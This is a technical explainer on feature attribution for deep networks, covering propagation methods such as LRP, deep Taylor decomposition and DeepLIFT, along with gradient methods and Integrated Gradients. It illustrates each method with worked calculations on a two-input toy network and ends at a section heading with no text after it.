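# Propagation-based feature attribution for deep networks and how surveys sort attribution methods into families

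## What is a feature attribution, and what do surveys of it try to sort?

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its contribution to that output. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries in a patient's record. Usually, a positive score means the feature raised the output and a negative score means the feature lowered it. For images, software typically overlays the scores on the picture as a coloured heatmap, also called a saliency map.

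People compute attributions mostly to find out what a model relies on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the test photographs contain the same snow, accuracy figures will not reveal the shortcut, but a heatmap with its highest scores on the snow might.

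*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which scores the training examples, and component attribution, which scores internal parts such as single neurons. Feature attribution here is also local, meaning that the scores apply to a single prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. A global method gives age one importance score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. Averaging the local scores gives a rough global picture, but it can make age seem moderately important when it decided a few cases and played no part in the rest.

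### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Running the network from input to output is called the forward pass.

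A classifier outputs one score per class, written f_c(x) for class c and input x. The score may be the raw output, called a logit, or a probability computed from all the logits. Anyone computing an attribution has to choose one of these scores first, because a pixel that raises the score for "cat" may well lower the score for "dog".

The backward pass runs from the output to the input. Training software uses it to compute derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with a tiny change in each earlier number. Many attribution methods reuse the backward pass, some with altered rules.

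The example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y  = h1 + 2·h2
```

For the input (2, 1), the forward pass gives h1 = ReLU(3) = 3 and h2 = ReLU(1) = 1, so y = 3 + 2·1 = 5.

The effect of x2 on the output of 5 depends on x1, as we can see by setting inputs to zero and running the network again. Setting only x2 to zero raises the output to 6, so x2 appears to lower it by 1. But when x1 is zero, the output is 1 with x2 and 0 without it, so x2 adds 1. The effect changes sign because of the second hidden neuron, h2, which has double weight in the output. Raising x2 lowers h2, but only while x1 is the larger input. When x1 is zero, the ReLU holds h2 at zero, and x2 affects the output only by raising h1.

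For this network and input, different established methods return the pairs (6, −1), (5, 0) and (4, 1), each of which adds up to 5. According to the first pair, x2 lowered the output. According to the second it had no effect, and according to the third it raised the output.

### Baseline and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formally defined attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Given a network, an input x with n features and a baseline input x′, an attribution is a vector (a1, …, an) in which each ai is the contribution of feature xi to the prediction. The baseline represents the absence of the features. They include it because people who blame something for an outcome compare that outcome with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for an image network, and a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code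 for a text network.

The removals above used the baseline (0, 0). Suppose a user picks (2, 0) instead. The output there is 6, so there is now a drop of 1 to explain, and x2 accounts for all of it because x1 has the same value in both inputs. The attribution changes only because the baseline does; the network and its prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar case, a model that multiplies two inputs, and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines.

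The choice of baseline can mislead readers if it goes unreported. Many methods give a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so a black baseline gives a black cat's fur no credit, however much the network relied on it. Some users therefore choose an average of the training images or a blurred copy of the input image as the baseline.

Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the output, or to the output minus its value at the baseline:

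a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′)

With a zero baseline, the two versions coincide for the example network, since its output at (0, 0) is 0 and the total is 5 either way. The property matters most where people use the model's numerical output directly. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data, where a complete attribution would account for the whole premium. Some methods lack this property. Removing one input at a time from the example network gives x1 a score of 5 − 1 = 4 and x2 a score of 5 − 6 = −1, which leaves 2 of the 5 unexplained.

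### Why the right division is not there to look up

Completeness rules out most lists of scores but still leaves infinitely many. For the example network, it gives one equation with two unknowns. For a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, it gives one equation with 30,000 unknowns, one for each input value. Wang and colleagues therefore describe attribution as an underdetermined system. To get a single answer, the designer of a method has to add requirements, called axioms, such as that a feature the model ignores must score zero. These axioms narrow the choice, but Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy them and still give useless explanations.

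People disagree about what the scores should measure, which makes it harder to add equations. The usual intuition is that removing an important feature should change the output a lot. But a network has no input that means "feature absent", so someone has to put another value in the feature's place. A photograph with a grey square in it, for example, may be unlike anything in the training data. If the network's output then drops, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from losing what was under the square and how much from the picture being unfamiliar.

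Attributions are also harder to check than classifications, because nobody has photographs labelled with the true contribution of every pixel to a particular network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that would separate the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. When their own method gave credit to the leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, they took this to mean that the surroundings helped the network. That is plausible, but a faulty method could have produced the same heatmap. Researchers can partly get around the problem by planting a shortcut in the training data and confirming that the model uses it, but this gives them a known answer for little besides the planted shortcut.

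### Faithfulness

Attribution scores are meant to be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which they reflect what the network actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. To show how far the two can differ, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model when it is correct and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

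So a sensible-looking heatmap is weak evidence that it matches the model's reasoning, and asking experts to grade heatmaps does not help much. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. That leaves indirect tests. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still cannot observe the decision process directly and rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

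Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Calling a whole family of methods faithful or unfaithful would likewise be too coarse to mean much.

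### Scores about the model, not the world

Even a perfectly faithful attribution would describe only the network. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then receives a non-zero score although it carries no information about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

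The simplest example of a suppressor, given in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), has two inputs, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is a signal and d is a disturbance. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly by giving a weight of −1 to x2, the suppressor, which contains only the disturbance. Haufe and colleagues list methods from several families that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (a propagation method from 2015), Integrated Gradients and methods that perturb the input. A high score for a feature therefore does not show that the feature is associated with the prediction target, still less that changing it would change the outcome for a patient.

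The score for x2 looks right as an account of the model's arithmetic, since the formula does subtract x2. But the output in cases like this one is statistically independent of the suppressor, and Haufe and colleagues question what it means to say that the model "uses" such a feature. The arithmetic reading is probably good enough for someone debugging the formula, but it is the wrong kind of information for someone looking for the causes of a disease.

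### Dozens of methods, a handful of families

Researchers cannot derive a single correct formula for attribution or check a method against known answers, so they have proposed many methods, each based on its own idea of what a contribution is. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that little work had gone into mapping the field, and offers a taxonomy. Sarpong and Commey draw on 56 papers that introduced methods and on ten earlier surveys. The methods often disagree. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows heatmaps from nine popular methods for the same photograph of a bird, and they vary a great deal.

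Surveys try to sort attribution methods into families whose members share a procedure, a formula or an assumption. This can save theorists work. If ten methods are versions of one formula, a proof about the formula covers all ten, and Deng and colleagues recommend working at the level of families for that reason. A user looking at a heatmap would also like to know from the method's family how far to trust the scores. It is not obvious that this is possible, because families are often based on how methods compute their scores, and two methods that compute them in similar ways could differ in how well they reflect the network.

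*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) made an early, simple division of attribution methods into two groups. Methods in the first group alter the input and run the network again, which measures real changes in the output but can take hours for one image. Methods in the second group compute all the scores by passing forward and backward through the network. They are usually much faster, but their scores are harder to tie to any actual change in the output.

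Finer divisions split the second group and make room for newer kinds of network. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a method of its own, still arranges most of its competitors along these lines. Four families are usual:

- Propagation methods pass the output score back to the inputs layer by layer, using rules other than the plain derivative.
- Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, and often multiply it by the feature's value.
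- Perturbation methods remove or alter features, run the network again and record how the output changes.
- Attention methods read the weights with which a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, combines information from different parts of its input.

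## How does a propagation method carry a prediction back to the input?

A propagation method starts from one number, usually the logit of the class to explain, and carries it back through the network one layer at a time. The share of this number that reaches a neuron is the neuron's relevance. At each step the method already has the relevances of one layer, and it works out those of the layer below with a weighted sum:

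R_j = Σ_k M_jk · R_k

Here k indexes the neurons of the upper layer, R_k is the relevance of neuron k, and M_jk is the fraction of that relevance passed to neuron j in the layer below. For a whole layer, this is a matrix-vector multiplication, and repeating it layer by layer carries relevance from the output to the input. Ordinary backpropagation has the same form, with the derivative of neuron k with respect to neuron j in place of M_jk. Propagation methods use other quantities instead of this derivative, and they differ from one another mainly in which quantity they use.

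The propagation takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Samek, Arras and colleagues put the speed at hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. However, the user needs access to the network's internal values and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

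Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, which sends relevance back along each connection in proportion to what came forward along it. In the forward pass, neuron j adds a_j·w_jk to the sum at neuron k, where a_j is the activation (output value) of neuron j and w_jk is the weight of the connection. The basic rule, LRP-0, sets M_jk to neuron j's share of that sum:

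M_jk = a_j·w_jk / (b_k + Σ_l a_l·w_lk)

The term b_k is the bias, a constant that neuron k adds to its sum regardless of the input. The example network has no biases, which simplifies the calculation. For the input (2, 1), the output is 5, of which h1 contributes 3 and h2 contributes 2.

```
from y:    h1 gets 3/5 of 5 = 3     h2 gets  2/5 of 5 =  2
from h1:   x1 gets 2/3 of 3 = 2     x2 gets  1/3 of 3 =  1
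from h2:   x1 gets 2/1 of 2 = 4     x2 gets −1/1 of 2 = −2
total:     x1 = 2 + 4 = 6           x2 = 1 − 2 = −1
```

The shares in the third line are 2 and −1 because the two inputs of h2 make contributions of opposite sign, so one gets more than the whole and the other gets a negative amount. If x2 were 1.9, the shares would be 20 and −19, and at exactly 2 the rule would divide by zero. The later rules all limit this behaviour in some way. In the table, z_jk means a_j·w_jk, a superscript plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of a number, and biases are left out.

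| Rule | Fraction M_jk | Usual place in an image network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_jk / Σ_l z_lk | topmost layers |
| LRP-ε | z_jk / (ε + Σ_l z_lk) | fully connected layers near the output |
| LRP-γ | a_j(w_jk + γw_jk⁺) / Σ_l a_l(w_lk + γw_lk⁺) | convolutional layers |
| LRP-αβ, with α − β = 1 | α·z_jk⁺ / Σ_l z_lk⁺ − β·z_jk⁻ / Σ_l z_lk⁻ | convolutional layers |
| z⁺ (LRP-αβ with α = 1, β = 0) | z_jk⁺ / Σ_l z_lk⁺ | default for all hidden layers |

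The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions altogether. In the example network this changes only what happens at h2, where x2 has a negative weight and so gets nothing:

```
from y:    h1 gets 3/5 of 5 = 3     h2 gets 2/5 of 5 = 2
from h1:   x1 gets 2/3 of 3 = 2     x2 gets 1/3 of 3 = 1
from h2:   x1 gets 2/2 of 2 = 2     x2 gets 0
total:     x1 = 2 + 2 = 4           x2 = 1 + 0 = 1
```

So x2 lowered the output according to LRP-0 but raised it according to the z⁺ rule, although both rules belong to the same method. Neither sign is clearly wrong, because the effect of x2 depends on x1.

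LRP-γ ranges between the two. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, so x1 contributes 2(1 + γ) to h2 while x2 still contributes −1. The total score of x2 is then 1 − 2/(1 + 2γ). Depending on the user's choice of γ, the same input can look harmful (−1 at γ = 0), irrelevant (0 at γ = 0.5) or helpful (close to 1 when γ is very large).

### Conservation, and where relevance leaks out

Each set of scores so far adds up to 5. A matrix preserves the total from one layer to the layer below if the fractions that leave each neuron add up to 1. For h2, the fractions are 2 and −1 under LRP-0, and 1 and 0 under the z⁺ rule. LRP's developers call this property conservation, and it implies completeness for the whole network.

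Conservation does little to narrow the choice of rule. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two heatmaps that satisfy it but explain nothing. One spreads the output evenly over all the pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel.

In real networks conservation holds only approximately, partly because of biases. LRP-0 assigns each bias a share of the relevance, and that share never reaches the heatmap because a bias is not an input. For example, when both inputs to the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) are 1, the hidden neuron outputs zero and the whole output of 1 comes from the output neuron's bias. LRP-0 therefore assigns all the relevance to that bias and a score of zero to both inputs.

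The other loss of relevance is deliberate. The ε in LRP-ε keeps the denominator away from zero, and it absorbs some relevance because the fractions then add up to less than 1. With ε = 1, the example network's scores shrink to about 2.92 and −0.21, so 2.29 of the original 5 is lost. The neuron h2 loses the largest fraction, one half, because its inputs nearly cancel. Samek and colleagues consider this useful because neurons with weak or contradictory inputs pass back less relevance, which makes the heatmap sparser and less noisy. But the scores no longer add up to the output.

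### Why one network gets several rules

Practitioners rarely apply one rule to every layer. Samek and colleagues explain that LRP-0 heatmaps become noisy in deep networks because the rule follows the network's gradient closely (in ReLU networks it coincides with gradient × input, as the next section shows). In deep networks the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical inputs even when the output hardly changes, a problem known as shattered gradients. They suggest keeping LRP-0 for the simple functions at the very top of the network. LRP-ε suits the fully connected layers and the highest convolutional layers.

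In the lower layers, a single pixel feeds many stacked convolutions, so it is hard to tell whether its own effect was positive or negative. Samek and colleagues find it more practical to credit groups of pixels together, which LRP-γ and LRP-αβ do by favouring positive contributions. The first layer needs another rule because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, and the rules for convolutional layers assume inputs of zero or more.

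A study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, follows this pattern, using LRP-ε with ε = 1 in the fully connected classification layer and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. In the resulting heatmaps, red pixels are evidence for the class and blue pixels are evidence against it.

The reasons for mixing rules are sensible, but they concern noise and readability. Samek and colleagues also report exceptions, such as the z⁺ rule, which is not selective enough on typical image classifiers but worked very well for deciding which parts of a network to prune. For a new task, they advise trying several combinations and keeping the best, if there is an objective measure of quality. If there isn't, LRP's developers have suggested inspecting the layers and asking "the human what kind of explanation is most understandable".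 That criterion selects for plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, conceded that its rules had been chosen mainly by heuristics. They proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical foundation for choosing them.

Taylor's theorem approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus its slope times the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the reference point x̃, called a root point, the approximation divides the whole output among the inputs, and input i gets its slope multiplied by (x_i − x̃_i). Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building, where the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the difference between the two contains only the building.

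Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore looks for one at each neuron, where the function is much simpler. In the example network, the relevance of h2 is 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), which equals 2 at the input (2, 1). Its slopes there are 2 for x1 and −2 for x2, and every point with x1 = x2 is a candidate root point.

- The root (0, 0) lies at distances 2 and 1, which gives the scores 2·2 = 4 and −2·1 = −2. This is LRP-0.
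- To reach the root (1, 1), only x1 has to move. The distances are 1 and 0, the scores are 2 and 0, and this is the z⁺ rule.
- The nearest root is (1.5, 1.5), at distances 0.5 and −0.5. Both inputs score 1. Montavon and colleagues call this the w² rule, because it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

Known rules thus correspond to choices of root point. The theory provides some guidance on this choice, mainly that a root should be an input the layer could receive. The z⁺ rule keeps the root non-negative, so it fits layers that follow a ReLU, while the w² rule fits a first layer whose inputs can be any number. On the example network, the w² rule yields (2.5, 2.5), a split that none of the other rules produced.

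For deeper networks the argument needs an approximation, because the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues approximate this relevance as the neuron's activation times a constant. This factor is exactly 2 for h2, but in a deep network it varies with the input. Samek and colleagues argue that summing over many neurons reduces the variation enough to ignore it.

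Montavon and colleagues tested the scheme on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit. Applying Taylor's theorem once to the whole network lost a large part of the relevance. Applying it neuron by neuron lost none, because the rules conserve relevance by construction in such a network. The neuron-by-neuron version also put most of the relevance on the target digit. This is better evidence for the scheme than conservation, although gradients alone found the target digit too.

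### The objection of Sixt and Landgraf

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory justifies either too little or too much. They analyze the exact form of the decomposition, before the upper layers are replaced with a constant.

A ReLU network is made up of linear regions, and its slopes are constant within each one. Taylor's theorem, as used here, gives a correct answer only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region. If the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the layer-by-layer result is just the network's gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point, which is gradient × input when the root is zero. The theory, however, was meant to find something more stable than the gradient.

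If the root points move, as they do under the z⁺ rule, the scores depend on how fast the root points move. Each layer's decomposition takes the derivative of the relevance above it, and that relevance already contains a root point, so the derivative includes the root point's rate of change. The theory restricts where a root point may lie but not this rate, so someone could justify any heatmap by choosing a suitable rate.

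Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the usual rules put their root points. They built a small, random three-layer network and ran 1,000 random inputs through it. Under each of the four rules they tried, some root points fell outside the input's linear region. Some gave the same network output as the original input, so moving to them explained none of that output. The network was untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee what the theory requires.

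The chapter by Samek and colleagues, which Sixt and Landgraf cite, gives a partial defence. If the upper layers act like a constant, a neuron's relevance is linear wherever that neuron is active, and a root at the edge of that area is legitimate. The disagreement is then about whether that constant changes between the input and the root. Sixt and Landgraf accept that it might not if both points lie in the same linear region, but their experiment shows that the root often lies outside the input's region.

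In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that many of these heatmaps barely depend on the network's later layers, a problem discussed in a later section. Arras, Osman and Samek replied in 2022 that z⁺ heatmaps had highlighted the right objects in a test with known answers, and that the problem might become serious only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the test and found that the heatmaps looked the same when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer.

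The objection removes a reason to trust LRP heatmaps before testing them, but it does not show that they are wrong. Sixt and Landgraf quote a review that had called LRP trustworthy because of its "theoretical underpinning". For the example network, the theory gives no grounds to prefer (6, −1) to (4, 1), so a user needs evidence from tests.

### DeepLIFT: one baseline for the whole network

Deep Taylor decomposition chooses a separate reference for each neuron, and the user never sees most of them. In DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*), the user chooses one baseline input, and a forward pass on it supplies the reference activation of every neuron. DeepLIFT then explains Δy, the difference between the output and its baseline value, by the differences between the inputs and their baseline values. The contributions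 must add up to Δy, a property called completeness.

DeepLIFT carries multipliers backward instead of relevances, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the input difference that caused it, like a slope measured over a finite distance. Multipliers multiply along a path and add across paths, as derivatives do. For the linear part of a layer, the multiplier is the weight, but the ReLU needs a separate rule.

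The Rescale rule divides the change in the ReLU's output by the change in its input. With the baseline (0, 0), every neuron in the example network has a reference activation of zero. The input and output of h1's ReLU therefore both rise from 0 to 3. For h2's ReLU, they rise from 0 to 1, so each ReLU gets a multiplier of 1.

```
multiplier of x1:   1·1·1 + 1·1·2    =  3     score: 2·3    =  6
multiplier of x2:   1·1·1 + (−1)·1·2 = −1     score: 1·(−1) = −1
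```

The product for each path is the weight into the hidden neuron times the ReLU's multiplier times the weight into the output. The result is the same as for LRP-0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, notes that the two methods give similar results when all reference activations are zero, but that in practice biases usually make some of them nonzero.

The network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), similar to one Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate saturation, shows how LRP-0 and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule differ. When both inputs are 1, removing either one doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. LRP-0 gave all the relevance to the bias. The Rescale rule credits each input with 0.5, because the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1. DeepLIFT never assigns anything to a bias, because a bias is the same in the forward passes for the input and the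 baseline.

The Rescale rule still gives misleading scores when inputs cancel. For a network that computes the smaller of two numbers, it gives the whole score to the smaller one, although the output depends on both. The RevealCancel rule addresses this by treating positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately. It averages how much the positive part changes the neuron's output when added before the negative part and when added after it, then does the same for the negative part. Averaging over both orders applies the idea behind the Shapley value within a single neuron.

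In the example network, h1 has no negative part, so x1 and x2 still get 2 and 1 from it. For h2, the positive part is 2 (from x1) and the negative part is −1 (from x2):

```
positive part first:    ReLU(2) − ReLU(0)   =  2
positive part second:   ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1)  =  1      average:  1.5
negative part first:    ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0)  =  0
negative part second:   ReLU(1) − ReLU(2)   = −1      average: −0.5

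via h2, weight 2:   x1 gets 2·1.5 = 3       x2 gets 2·(−0.5) = −1
total:              x1 = 2 + 3 = 5          x2 = 1 − 1 = 0
```

The final scores are (5, 0). The harm x2 does through h2 exactly offsets its help through h1.

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the Rescale and RevealCancel rules on artificial DNA sequences 200 letters long, into which they had planted two short patterns. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences that contained both. Rescale sometimes gave a clearly present pattern a score of zero or less, and RevealCancel corrected this. But RevealCancel also picks up contributions to neurons that never fired, which may be only noise. The cleanest scores came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. So DeepLIFT users, like LRP users, choose rules by depth, though in this experiment Shrikumar and colleagues could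 check the choice against the planted patterns.

### Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation

Some propagation methods change ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass, because a small change to that input has no effect on the output. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013, ignores that input and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation, from 2014, blocks the signal in either case.

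In the example network, none of the three methods blocks any signal at (2, 1), so they all return the plain derivatives, (3, −1). At (1, 2), h2 is zero. Ordinary and guided backpropagation then block the signal at h2 and return (1, 1). Deconvolution passes it through and still returns (3, −1), as though h2 were active.

The test on negative signals matters when a hidden neuron lowers the output. Suppose h2 has a weight of −2 instead of 2, and the input is again (2, 1). The derivatives are now −1 for x1 and 3 for x2. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard the −2 and return (1, 1), so the heatmap doesn't show that raising x1 would lower the output. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, these two methods can miss inputs that lower a class's score.

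Neither method conserves the output value as it propagates backward, so the numbers it returns are not shares of the output. Montavon and colleagues observe that deconvolution was not meant to give pixel values any defined meaning beyond forming a pattern people can interpret. Surveys still tend to list both methods beside LRP, and *When Explanations Lie* analyses them together as modified backpropagation.

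Excitation backpropagation works much like the z⁺ rule, but it treats the backward pass as a series of random choices. It starts at the output and at each step moves to a neuron in the layer below, with probability proportional to that neuron's activation times its weight, never following a negative weight. A pixel's score is the probability of ending at that pixel. For the example network at (2, 1), the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which are the z⁺ scores of 4 and 1 divided by the output of 5.

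### DynamicLRP: rules for operations instead of layers

Every method in this section needs a rule for each kind of layer, and new kinds keep appearing. LSTMs, an older type of network for text and time series, multiply one neuron's value (the signal) by another's (the gate). Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, dividing it equally between the two, or dividing it in proportion to their values. Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal clearly did best in tests on language data. Transformers needed further rules for attention, which a later section covers. The software that implements these rules supports only a fixed list of models.

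Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to avoid writing new rules for each new architecture. Their method, DynamicLRP, attaches the rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records every operation of the forward pass in a graph so that it can compute derivatives automatically. DynamicLRP goes backward through the same graph, applying a relevance rule at each operation instead of computing a derivative. A new architecture needs no new rules as long as its operations already have them.

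The graph stores only the values needed to compute derivatives. The derivative of a + b with respect to either number is 1, so the software does not keep a and b, but a relevance rule needs them to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value. From there it recomputes the missing numbers, divides the relevance at the addition and passes it down to the point it has reached. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time is at most a constant factor greater than that of an ordinary backward pass.

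With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. To test the scores, Lee and Millan Arias blurred images in two orders, most relevant parts first and least relevant parts first, and measured the gap between the effects on the output. On VGG16, an older image network, the gap was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP package. On an image transformer it was 1.46, the same as for software written specially for transformers. They had set DynamicLRP's rules to imitate that software, so the tie mainly confirms that a general method can reproduce the specialised one. DynamicLRP was faster than the existing software on the transformer but slower on VGG16, and it used more memory on both.

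Working with operations also makes the attribution depend on how the network's code is written. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two numbers. If a programmer computed h2 by adding x1 and −x2, with values 2 and −1, this rule would give x1 two thirds of the relevance and x2 one third, both positive. If the same sum came from a matrix multiplication, the LRP-0 fractions of 2 and −1 could apply instead, and the relevance of x2 would change sign again.

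## How do gradient methods work, and when do they agree with propagation?

Gradient methods use the ordinary derivative, which propagation methods replace with their own rules. The gradient is the list of the output's derivatives with respect to each input. At the input (2, 1), both hidden neurons of the example network are active, so near that point the network computes y = (x1 + x2) + 2(x1 − x2) = 3x1 − x2. Its gradient there is (3, −1).

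In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed an early method for image networks that displays the gradient almost unchanged. Papers often call it saliency. According to Wang and colleagues, it takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour pixel, keeps the largest of the three. The heatmap shows where a small change would move the class score most, but the absolute value hides whether increasing an input would raise or lower the score. The inputs of the example network would score 3 and 1.

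### From slopes to contributions

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, but a feature with a large gradient may contribute little to the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second investment. But if the person has $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. The method known as gradient × input calculates these contributions by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value.

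For the example network, gradient × input gives (6, −1), which adds up to the output of 5. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the method is complete in this way for every ReLU network without biases. In such a network, raising all the inputs by 1% raises every neuron by 1%, including the output. The gradient gives that rise in the output as 1% of the sum of each input times its derivative, so the sum must equal the output. Sarpong and Commey list the method as complete only for linear models, which is too strict, since the example network is not linear.

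This argument fails for networks with biases. For y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the network on which LRP-0 and DeepLIFT disagreed, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero. Gradient × input therefore scores both inputs zero, although together they raise the output from 0 to 1. The output has saturated, meaning that small changes to the inputs no longer affect it.

SmoothGrad addresses the noise in gradient heatmaps. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. In the example network, the gradient is (3, −1) when x1 is the larger input and (1, 1) when x2 is. At (2, 1.9), noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts roughly half the copies on each side of the boundary x1 = x2, so the average gradient is close to (2, 0).

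Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's average gradient is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at each point is the original output averaged over the same noise. SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different model from the original, and more noise increases the difference. If the user averages the gradients' absolute values instead, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

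### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to cope with saturation. It averages the gradients at all points on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies each average by the feature's change from the baseline:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated network, along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both derivatives are 1 until the inputs add up to 1 at the halfway point, and 0 after that. Each derivative averages 0.5, so each input scores 0.5, as it did under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

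Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, each input changes at the constant rate x_i − x′_i, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). Integrating it term by term gives the sum of the scores, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). This still holds for ReLU networks as long as the line crosses the kinks of the ReLUs only at isolated points.

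For the example network, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (6, −1), the same as gradient × input. Every point on the line from the baseline to the input is a scaled-down copy of the input, α·(2, 1). The sums at the hidden neurons are 3α and α, which stay positive, so the same neurons are active along the whole line and the gradient is always (3, −1). With a bias, the sums would not shrink in proportion to the input, and a neuron could switch on or off along the line.

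In most networks the integral has no simple formula, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points. This makes the method that many times slower than computing a single gradient.

The averaging can also produce odd rankings. Srinivas and Fleuret describe a function whose slopes are (1, 3) while both inputs are at most 1, and (3, 1) once both exceed 1. From a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients scores the inputs 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive that the ranking flips although the slopes at the two points are identical. The method can be defended on the grounds that 4 of the 6 units of output at (1.5, 1.5) build up in the region where the second input has the steeper slope.

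### The choice of path

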